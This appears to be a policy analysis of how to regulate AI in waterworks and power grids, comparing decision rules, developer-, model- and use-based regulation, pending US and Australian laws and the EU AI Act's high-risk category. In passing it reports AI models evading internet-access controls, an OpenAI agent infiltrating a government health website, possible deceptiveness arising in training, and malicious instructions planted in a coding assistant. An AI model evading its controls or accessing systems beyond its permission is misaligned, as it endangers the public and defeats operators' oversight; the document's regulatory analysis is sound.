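| Bounded use | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Unrestricted use | 0 | 90 | 990 | 990 |

Under this rule, bounded use is the best option, which seems to match common sense better than the ban does. The rule counts missed benefits as well as harm, and like maximin it needs no probabilities.

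A weakness of the minimax regret rule is that adding a policy the regulator rejects can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes building a large, manually operated reserve plant. Its payoff is -50 if the AI proves reliable or uneven, but 80 if the AI proves hazardous, because the plant can then supply the neighbouring towns. Its largest regret is 150, so the regulator rejects it. But the best possible result in the hazardous case has risen from -10 to 80, so bounded use now has a regret of 110 there, while the ban's largest regret is still 100. Under the rule, the regulator should therefore switch from bounded use to the ban, even though nobody is going to build the reserve plant. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing policies that the regulator is sure to reject.

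The American statistician Leonard Savage, after whom the regret rule is often named, lost faith in this family of methods. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical schools that define probability as long-run frequency. He had come to give the central role to personal probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something.

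### Choosing by the odds

With personal probabilities, the regulator can calculate an expected value by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. If the probabilities of reliable, uneven and hazardous AI are 70%, 25% and 5%, the expected value of bounded use is 0.7 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 − 0.05 × 30 = 50.5.

| Odds (reliable / uneven / hazardous) | Ban | Bounded use | Unrestricted use |
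|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | -0.5 | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 90 / 9 / 1 | -0.1 | 57.3 | 75.5 |

The regulator should choose bounded use under the first set of odds. Under the second, which is more optimistic about AI, unrestricted use is much better, even though it carries a 1% chance of disaster.

If the chance of uneven AI stays at 10% and the chance of hazardous AI is *h*, bounded use is worth 58 − 90*h* and unrestricted use is worth 85 − 1,100*h*. The two are equal when *h* is 27/1,010, or about 2.7%. A regulator who believes the chance of hazardous AI is 2% should therefore lift the restrictions, while one who believes it is 3% should keep them.

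Well-informed forecasters disagree so widely about the next few years of AI that no one can tell a 2% probability from a 3% one here. Expected value is a good rule for an insurer with thousands of similar claims to study. A regulator of AI in waterworks can use it to see which disagreements matter, but should distrust anyone who takes the final answer directly from the table.

### Keeping options open

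So far we have assumed that the regulator makes one choice and keeps it for ten years. If it can learn and change its mind, a policy that keeps other choices available has an additional benefit, called option value.

The regulator could start with bounded use, find out within a year which kind of AI it is dealing with, and switch to the best policy for the other nine years. Under the same optimistic odds, and assuming that the payoffs build up evenly over the ten years, this approach has an expected value of 89.9, compared with 75.5 for unrestricted use that can't be undone. Waiting a year is worth about 14 points, although unrestricted use looked better when the regulator had to choose once.

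If operators could easily give up unrestricted use after a year, starting with it would be worth 91.7, slightly more than the cautious start. But this figure unrealistically spreads the loss of 1,000 from a disaster evenly over ten years. If the whole loss fell in the first year, the value would drop to 82.7. The case for a cautious start therefore depends on whether people can undo unrestricted use in time and on whether they learn something in the first year. A year of bounded use may reveal little about how the AI would behave with more authority.

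Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", under which governments avoid restrictive rules for now and prepare to regulate competently later. Governments would protect whistleblowers, hire experts, improve the testing of AI and require developers to report on their models. Winter and Bullock support spending almost unlimited public money on this because AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They claim the burden on companies would be negligible. An abandoned US reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

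The standard objection is that officials who are given new powers will start finding reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures provide information and staff rather than new powers to forbid things, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026) admits that nobody can promise the new authorities will never be abused. He also accepts that the proposal does not go far enough for supporters of strict rules.

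Winter and Bullock write mainly about AI developers, which leaves a more serious gap for infrastructure, because a government can preserve its own options while water companies lose theirs. A regulator with excellent staff and complete data could still find in 2031 that half the plants cannot run without the AI. To preserve operators' options, regulators would at least have to require plants now to keep a working alternative to the AI. That costs money every year, so the claim that safety and innovation need not conflict is less convincing here than when the burden is an email every few months.

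### Looking for a policy that survives disagreement

In robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND research institute, analysts test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Mengesha contrasts this with "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials first agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. When they can't agree, they either do nothing or commit to a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

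We can do a small version of this with the table by checking which policy has the highest expected value under every combination of odds. Bounded use always does when the chance of hazardous AI is between 4% and 66%, however the remaining probability is split between reliable and uneven AI. People who put the chance of hazardous AI at 5% and people who put it at 50% can therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement. Below 4%, the best policy depends on how likely uneven AI is. If the chance of hazardous AI is 1%, for instance, bounded use is still best when the chance of uneven AI is above 23%.

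A proper analysis would also vary the payoffs, which matters more. The table assumes that bounded use limits the damage from hazardous AI to 30, but the damage could be greater if an agent found a way around the limits or tired staff approved whatever it recommended.

| Loss under bounded use if the AI is hazardous | Chance of hazardous AI at which bounded use is always best |
|---|---|
| 30 | 4% to 66% |
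| 200 | 5% to 17% |
| 500 | 7.4% to 7.5% |

If the limits prevent only half of the disaster, the agreement almost disappears. Minimax regret is even more sensitive, since it switches to the ban once the loss exceeds 110. A regulator considering bounded use would do better to test the limits on the AI than to refine forecasts of its future capabilities.

Mengesha applies this kind of thinking to what happens after safeguards fail. She argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and say too little about how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together. She proposes a public register of scenarios, where each organisation would file in advance what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it has set aside. A water company might have to explain how it would manage if its supplier withdrew the AI model overnight. Organisations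 could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Uncertainty makes such cooperation harder to achieve voluntarily. In experiments modelled on climate change, players must together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapse when the players don't know how much is enough, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Water companies deciding how much to spend on shared emergency staff may face a similar problem.

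The obvious objection to the register is that organisations don't have to keep their promises. Mengesha accepts this and adds that they may file detailed plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, but still argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need time to learn. Mengesha's example is the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report disease outbreaks. Countries' ability to do so has lagged behind their formal commitments. That is a reason to start early, but it also shows that a commitment can exist for years without the capacity to meet it. Infrastructure regulators have an advantage because an inspector can test this capacity by asking a plant to run without its AI for a shift.

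### The limits of the example

The example can show how the rules work and where they disagree, but it can't show that bounded use is the right policy for real waterworks. Bounded use does well largely because the table gives it 60% of the benefit of unrestricted use and 3% of the disaster losses. Someone who believes supervision destroys most of the benefit would use a figure below 60% and might reach a different conclusion. Evidence on how much benefit restrictions remove could improve that figure.

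The three cases also leave out a lot. An AI might be reliable for four years and become hazardous after an update. The regulator's first choice would then matter less than how quickly it noticed the change. Review triggers, which are events or measurements fixed in advance that oblige the regulator to reopen a rule, are meant to help it notice such changes quickly. A policy that suits a waterworks might also be reckless on an electricity grid, where staff have much less time to correct a mistake.

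Finally, the table puts money, convenience and human lives on one scale. If the -1,000 stands for a hundred deaths, each death counts for 10 points, or a tenth of the benefit of reliable AI. A regulator who thought each death should count for 50 points would use -5,000 instead. With uneven AI still at 10%, the chance of hazardous AI needed to change the choice would then fall from 2.7% to about 0.5%. Better forecasts of AI would not determine how many points a death should count for.

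## Should the rules bind the AI developer, the model or the infrastructure operator?

A government that wants to keep AI from poisoning a town's water can write three kinds of rules. Model-based rules set conditions on the AI model, such as a safety test before release. Company-based rules cover the developer as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models. Use-based rules limit what the water company may let any AI do.

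Each option has an advantage. A developer can fix a flaw once for every customer, while a thousand waterworks would each have to discover it and work around it. Company-based rules can also deal with dangers that arise before anyone buys the product. Restrictions on operators would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because OpenAI was testing the models itself. Use-based rules apply at the waterworks itself, which controls the chlorine dose and already has an inspector.

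### Rules for models

The American AI Security Act, which two members of the US House introduced in November 2026, takes the model-based approach. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The agency would not be testing for bad advice about chlorine, so a model that gives such advice could still pass.

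Such laws also need a way to decide which models they cover. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that this number is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Developers can now also improve a model's performance by giving it more time on each question, which does not add to its training compute.

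Even measuring the computing used to train a model is difficult. It is unclear whether a developer should count the computing that produced artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and was restarted. If a model keeps learning after its release, all of its ordinary use might count as training. Two states could settle these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold.

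Lawmakers could instead name dangerous properties in the rules, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties, and the public currently depends on developers to find them.

More basically, training compute doesn't measure what a model controls in infrastructure. A small model that a vendor has trained to open circuit breakers might use a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations and still be able to black out a city, while even the largest model can do little harm to the grid if the utility uses it to draft newsletters.

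### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers according to how much they spend, for example by covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after leaving the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time.

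A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, so legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often. Start-ups would also stay below it. A developer that split itself into several firms to avoid the law would be easy to spot, since there are only five to ten American companies at the frontier by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. US courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one.

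The duties could be as light as publishing test results or as heavy as the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act is near the heavy end because AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether it would cover a utility that trains its own grid model.

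Company-based rules become inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer, though they would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure more resilient, probably using frontier AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends less on the model than on the systems and processes around it, and they expect frontier companies to build and control the most important of those systems. A second gap, which they do not discuss, is that in a power station the utility and its suppliers build and control these systems. The utility and its suppliers decide which manuals the assistant can read, which commands it can send and who checks those commands. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore a good reason to regulate the operator when AI is used in a control room.

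### Rules for uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against use-based regulation relies heavily on HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and similar services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this kind of paperwork to deter companies from adopting AI. Use-based regulation would also require lawmakers to foresee how AI will be used, even though new uses keep appearing.

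Unforeseeable uses of AI are a serious problem for regulating the whole economy, but much less so for regulating a waterworks. Nobody can list everything a future model might do, but engineers already know the plant's physical limits. The regulator can therefore write rules about the equipment. For example, it could require a person's approval before any AI changes the chlorine dose by more than a tenth. That rule will make as much sense in 2031 as it does now, whichever model the company is using.

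The main argument for use-based rules when a technology is unpredictable is that regulators can enforce them without understanding the model. This is true of rules that limit the AI's authority. An inspector can check the dose limit in a pump's controller without knowing anything about the model. But a rule that "the AI must be accurate and robust" is also a rule about use, and nobody can tell whether a plant complies with it without understanding the model, so it brings back the uncertainty the regulator was trying to avoid. HB 1709 had the same problem, since it would have required ordinary businesses to answer technical questions that expert researchers might have struggled with.

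Even limits on an AI's authority depend on its capability. A limit works only if the AI cannot get around it, and OpenAI's models got around the controls on their internet access. A better model can also turn a minor use into a major one while its permissions stay the same. Suppose an assistant only answers questions about a plant's manuals. If by 2031 its answers are so good that the engineers ask it about everything and no longer check, it will in practice be running the plant.

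A regulator can infer the maximum damage from a plant's potential for harm, but not how close a given AI will come to causing it. Regulators can write rules early and with some confidence if equipment enforces them, but they should expect to revise any rule that depends on staff continuing to behave as they do today.

### What the operator cannot see

Most operators buy their AI and can see very little of how it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that some of the most worrying properties, such as deceptiveness, develop during training, and that users can seldom detect them. A water company can check a model's answers to its own questions, but it can't find out how the model will behave in situations the company never thought to test.

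Suppliers can also fail in ways that rules on their customers would not prevent. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. If many plants rely on the same few models, one fault of this kind could affect all of them.

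Separate testing is wasteful too. If fifty water companies each ran the 300,000 trials it takes to show an error rate below one in 100,000, they would run 15 million trials on the same model and have to repeat them after the next update. The developer could run the trials once for everyone, but each company would still need a smaller test of its own because the developer would not know each plant's river, tanks and alarms.

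Operators therefore need something from developers, even under strict rules on use.

### What developer laws give an operator

The table covers six measures as of early December 2026. Its sources are a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, for the two states; Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) for Australia; and Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) for Congress.

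| Measure | Status | Main duties of developers | Effect on AI in a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents | None directly, but operators can read the frameworks |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | None directly |
| Australian plan | Announced in November 2026, no draft law | Maintain security, allow independent evaluation, publish frameworks, report incidents rapidly | None directly, since the duties cover only frontier AI companies |
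| FRONTIER Act, US | Introduced in July 2026, under revision | Publish frameworks and a report on each model, pay for outside audits | None directly, but the reports would describe intended uses and restrictions |
| MONITOR Act, US | Introduced in December 2026 | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Could keep a model off the market |
| SAFE AI Act, US | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Admit government evaluators, meet federal safety standards, accept liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Could keep a model off the market and help victims recover damages |

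None of these measures specifies what a utility may let AI do. Nor does the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US government order the most powerful systems to shut down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also left most organisations that deploy AI outside its direct scope.

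Rules that bind the developer benefit an operator indirectly. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended use, any general restrictions and the results of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. A utility might learn from the report that the developer advises against using the model in safety systems.

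However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped someone develop a weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If an assistant mistakenly recommends the wrong chlorine dose, a tired employee accepts it, and 60 people become seriously ill, the incident would not count. The assistant was advising a person, it did not evade anyone's control, and a mistake is not an assault. A developer could probably comply with the bill without ever studying this kind of failure, although it is one of the most likely ways for AI to hurt people through a water supply.

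Incident reports would also bypass the people who run plants. Under the July text, developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Commerce Department, which would send Congress anonymised summaries once a year. The reporting section does not require developers to warn customers. Australia's plan has a similar gap so far. The government announced it alongside the findings of a review into an OpenAI agent that had infiltrated a government health website, and called the disclosure of that incident inadequate. The plan would require developers to notify the government rapidly, but Piper Alderman lists the meanings of "incident" and "rapidly" among the questions still open.

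All three proposals in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. From January 2027, the parties will split control of Congress and the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

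Infrastructure regulators need not wait, because these bills leave them room to act. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That restriction concerned developers, so a state utility commission could presumably still have limited how its utilities use AI. A revision that one of the sponsors outlined in November would also preserve stronger state laws on developers.

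Operators should also be careful about how much weight they put on developers' evidence, because a law can require developers to publish test results before anyone knows how to run the tests properly. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist.

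### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy and water. AI would then have a lead federal agency, which would share warnings about threats and develop security standards with the industry. AI companies would also have to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law. A water company that uses a model run in a data centre depends on that data centre much as it depends on its electricity supplier, which is some reason to protect both.

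CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector. Its systems should form a coherent group, disrupting them should be debilitating, existing rules should leave a gap, and coordination should help. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes all four, mainly because so many services depend on a few models and no existing agency has authority to match the risks.

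In 2024 the government declined to designate two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials explained that space was already part of many sectors, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. The reason given for space could also apply to AI, which is spreading through every sector, and data centres already belong to the information technology sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that other agencies already oversee space systems, but not AI, and that AI faces threats of its own, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the poisoning of its training data. The point about threats is convincing, but the point about oversight would be weaker if Congress passed any of the three bills, since AI would then have a regulator too.

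A bigger worry is the breadth of the proposed sector, which would include chip designers, chip factories, data centres, model developers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The Mercatus Center has the same complaint about the existing sectors. It noted in 2024 that companies still didn't know whether the incident-reporting law would apply to them, two years after Congress passed it. It preferred a short list of systems that the country cannot do without. Americans for Responsible Innovation would narrow the focus somewhat by asking the lead agency to identify the most important AI organisations and concentrate on those.

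Designation could help keep the model secure and available, but it would not change what a waterworks may do with AI. It might also reassure operators that they can safely depend on the model, which would be a problem if its advice were poor.

### Dividing the duties

It is reasonable to give each duty to whoever has the knowledge or control to carry it out. Developers know how they trained and tested the model and when they are about to change it, so they should supply test results and known failures, give notice of updates, and warn customers directly when something goes wrong. Operators control what the AI is connected to and who checks it, so they should set and enforce the limits inside the plant. The sector's regulator knows how badly a plant can fail and can compare many plants, so it should decide which uses are acceptable and what evidence an operator must have before giving AI more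 authority.

Regulators can get developers to do much of their share without a new law on developers. A water regulator with authority over safety could forbid high-consequence uses of any model whose developer has not supplied the required evidence, and developers that wanted the business would have to supply it. Tam already advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers, restrict the AI's permissions and keep a way to suspend it. A large utility may be able to negotiate good terms, but a village waterworks can't, and a standard list of evidence required by the regulator would mean it didn't have to. Some developers may decide that waterworks are too small a market, leaving the plants with a worse model or none.

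Because the tests are still immature, the order of the requirements matters. If the basic limits apply to every model and good evidence only allows the operator to relax them, a misleading test result does less damage. If the operator instead starts with wide authority and has to cut back when bad evidence appears, the town suffers the consequences of any gap in the testing.

Duties are hardest to assign to suppliers that sit between the model developer and the infrastructure operator. A utility often buys an assistant from a vendor that built it on another company's model, chose the documents it reads and connected it to the plant's screens. The FRONTIER Act places duties on companies that train frontier models, and such a vendor may never have trained one. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by giving separate duties to those who supply a high-risk system and those who use it. Without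 such a rule, the simplest solution is to hold the operator responsible for the whole product and let it pass duties on by contract. An operator that cannot find out from its vendor which model the assistant uses should probably not connect it to equipment such as pumps.

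## Which uses do general AI rules restrict?

Two general texts deal directly with AI in infrastructure such as waterworks and power grids. The joint guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published in December 2025 advises operators against particular uses of AI, but compliance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding law. It does not ban using AI to run a water supply or an electricity grid, but it attaches duties to some of those uses from December 2027.

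### The cyber agencies' advice

The agencies' firmest advice is that operators should not let language models make safety decisions, meaning decisions that protect people or property from physical harm. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own in an industrial plant, and that language models sometimes give staff plausible but made-up answers. They list unsafe conditions, damaged equipment and halted production among the possible results.

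They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because an AI system may be too slow for some control tasks with strict time limits. Such delays matter more when the AI takes part in control. Having a person in the loop doesn't make the system faster, so in practice the advice leaves the quickest decisions to conventional automation.

Some of these reasons will become less persuasive as AI improves. An operator could argue in 2028 that a new model makes fewer mistakes than its staff, which would weaken the point about reliability. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Better AI would probably make that problem worse, because staff would have less reason to practise.

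The guidance on language models covers decisions made by the models but not their recommendations, so a utility has still followed it if a tired employee closes a valve on an AI assistant's advice. The agencies do, however, suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, which helps if staff have the time.

Everything in the guidance is a recommendation, often softened with "where possible". No inspector checks whether a utility has followed it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A water or energy regulator could make parts of it a licence condition, but would first have to tighten wording such as "limit active control", which doesn't specify how much control is too much.

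The guidance has the advantage of applying to a village waterworks as well as a national grid, and to machine learning, language models and agents, however the supplier describes the product. The AI Act covers a much narrower range of both infrastructure and AI systems.

### The AI Act's infrastructure category

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Hospitals and payment networks are not on the list, although AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can be high-risk by a separate route.

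In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission interprets the category as having three conditions, all of which must hold, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The supplier must intend the system as a safety component, its use must fall in one of the listed sectors, and the operator must be a "critical entity". National governments give this legal status to particular organisations under another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

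To be a safety component, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft names six ways of doing so:

- watching for situations that could lead directly to physical harm
- spotting maintenance needs that could directly weaken the infrastructure if nobody dealt with them
- shielding the infrastructure itself so that no physical harm occurs
- keeping possible harm under control or within limits
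- reducing the effects of harm once it has happened
- running or overseeing another system that has a safety function

Systems that only inform staff, organise work or improve efficiency fall outside the category. Some Annex III systems can also avoid high-risk status because they do only minor or supporting work. McCann FitzGerald expects this exception to matter little here, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

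The guidelines may still change. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor. In September the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, part of its help service for companies, still referred to draft guidelines. The final version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

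In July, after the draft came out, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's preamble, a system does not have a safety function if it is meant solely for user assistance, optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

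### Where the draft draws the line

The test is easier to understand from the Commission's examples than from the definitions. The table pairs systems that look alike but are classified differently.

| High-risk | Not high-risk | Why the second is outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | AI that analyses traffic and suggests improvements | It triggers no changes, and traffic can flow without it |
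| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | AI that forecasts electricity demand | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | The existing safety systems work independently of it |
| AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges | Patrol robots in heating plants | The robots only detect problems and cannot intervene |
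| AI cameras and radar that guard an electricity site | AI that watches a grid's computer network for intruders | It serves only cybersecurity |

The distinction between the two traffic systems is the easiest to defend. A failure in the first may give crossing streams of cars a green light at once, while a failure in the second gives a planner a poor suggestion and time to notice it.

The bridge and the robots are harder to reconcile. The bridge system also only detects things, and someone else has to close the bridge. The European Commission reasons that if the system missed a heavy load, people could be on the bridge when it collapsed. But a robot that missed a leak of hot steam could also leave people in danger, and the first of the six safety functions is detecting such situations.

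A supplier could describe one grid-monitoring product in any of three ways and reasonably expect its classification to depend on the description. The anomaly detection system in the table, which supports decisions about stability and shutdown, is high-risk. The Commission excludes AI that detects anomalies in grid data "so that they are checked by the human operator" from this category, because it only enriches decision-making. It also excludes a system that predicts outages and warns the control centre, whose staff can then switch loads to prevent them.

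The Commission's outage example rests on the point that no outage follows when the system wrongly predicts one. The Commission says much less about the opposite error, in which the system misses an outage and staff who have learned to rely on it do nothing. It responds that the warning is only one of several safeguards, which is true as long as the others still work and people still watch them.

In another example, AI forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts could mislead the operator and electricity traders, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still excludes the system because the link to harm is indirect.

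The test for ordinary products is stricter. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), an article on the same draft, describes AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The Commission counts it as a safety component whatever purpose the supplier states, because a failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. Some difference makes sense because the appliance's AI acts directly on a flame, while a grid forecast has its effect through people's decisions. But the forecast gets less scrutiny than the appliance even though it can disturb a whole grid.

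An AI that sets the chlorine dose in a waterworks is not among these examples. Its purpose looks protective because chlorine prevents disease, but a supplier could instead sell it as a way to automate dosing and save chemicals, which sounds like the excluded purposes. The part of the new definition about dangerous failures should still cover it, since a wrong dose can make people ill. However, the Commission's infrastructure examples make little use of that part, so a water company could not be sure whether the definition covers the AI.

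### What high-risk status requires

Most duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the system or had it developed. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider must assess and reduce the risks of the specific product and write detailed technical documentation. Before selling the system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, declare that it does and attach the EU's CE mark. Providers register infrastructure systems at national level, whereas most other Annex III systems go into an EU database. The operator has lighter duties, mainly to assign competent people to oversee the AI.

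An independent body must check some AI systems, but among the Annex III uses this requirement currently covers only biometric systems such as face recognition. The supplier of an AI system that monitors grid stability therefore assesses its own product, and national authorities can examine the assessment afterwards.

None of this limits what the AI may do. The Act doesn't cap how much an AI may change the chlorine dose on its own, and it doesn't list valves that only a person may open. It deals with problems such as unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and weak resistance to attack by requiring tests and paperwork about the system itself. A regulator can't enforce these rules without understanding the model, but could enforce a limit on the pump without that understanding.

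The Act and the joint guidance also treat human supervision differently. The cyber agencies treat having a person in the loop as a reason to accept more AI in a plant. Under the EU draft, human involvement does not remove high-risk status, because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). Supervision is one of the duties that come with the status. This principle is sensible, since a tired supervisor may approve anything, but the Commission applies it inconsistently, because several of the grid examples partly depend on a person checking the output.

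### Agents with no stated safety purpose

Developers usually sell frontier AI agents for general uses such as writing, coding and research, not for a safety purpose. Under the draft guidelines, these agents can still fall into a category that depends on purpose. If a developer presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent helping to run a control room.

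A developer can stay outside the high-risk category by clearly ruling out these uses in all its materials. The duties may then pass to the customer. For example, a water company might connect such an agent to its pressure readings and rely on it to warn of a burst main. If the company is a critical entity, it has probably turned a general system into a high-risk one, and it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. It would then have to document and assess a model that it did not train and cannot inspect, for a use the developer had ruled out.

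This arrangement has some merit because it holds the company that chose the dangerous use responsible for it. It may also push operators towards vendors willing to act as the provider. But the burden would be heavy for a small operator, and some would probably not realise they had taken it on.

Utilities can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a job among several agents. According to Mondaq's article on the draft, the Commission treats connected agents as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent reads the sensors, another chooses a response and a third sends the command, the three would count as one system.

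Gradual changes in use are harder to classify. A company may buy an assistant to search manuals, and its engineers may come to consult it about every alarm without anyone deciding to give it a safety purpose. Staff use of a public chatbot is even harder to classify if they tell no one, since the company may not know about it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify when a change in habits becomes a change of purpose.

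Suppose an AI agent drafts a new program for the chlorine pump's controller, an engineer approves it, and the agent then has nothing more to do with the pump. The finished program may contain no AI. The Commission's infrastructure examples also don't settle whether this agent was ever a safety component, because none of them covers AI that writes control software.

### Who and what the category leaves out

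The supplier makes the initial decision on whether its system is high-risk, based on its own statement of what the system is for, and national authorities supervise that decision. This gives suppliers a clear test to apply before they sell anything, but it also gives less scrupulous ones a reason to write "decision support" in the brochure and leave out the word "safety". Under the draft, a system's purpose is judged from its advertising, contracts and technical documents together, which partly guards against this, but the authorities would still need enough staff to read them.

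The operator's legal status matters just as much. If two towns on the same river use the same AI to monitor water pressure, but a large company with critical-entity status supplies one and a small utility without it supplies the other, only the first town's system is high-risk. Limiting the rule to critical entities spares small operators the cost of compliance and covers the places where a failure would affect the most people. But the small utility probably has fewer engineers to catch a mistake, and unsafe water would be just as dangerous to its customers.

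Suppliers may not know whether a customer is a critical entity. Operators do not have to tell them, presumably because a list of the most important sites would interest attackers. McCann FitzGerald notes that an operator can instead require compliance with the rules for high-risk AI in its purchasing documents.

Tools intended only for cybersecurity are outside the category. The Commission's example is a tool that alerts security staff and works independently of the systems that control the grid, so excluding it is reasonable. Suppliers could argue that a tool that can also disconnect suspicious devices still serves only cybersecurity, but if it mistook a pump controller for an intruder and disconnected it, staff would lose control of the pump.

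The rules are most lenient for systems already in use. The Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some city-run utilities, must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Under the European Union's amendment, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. For example, a company could sell a grid monitoring system to one utility in November 2027 and to fifty more in 2030, and every unit would be exempt if the design stayed the same.

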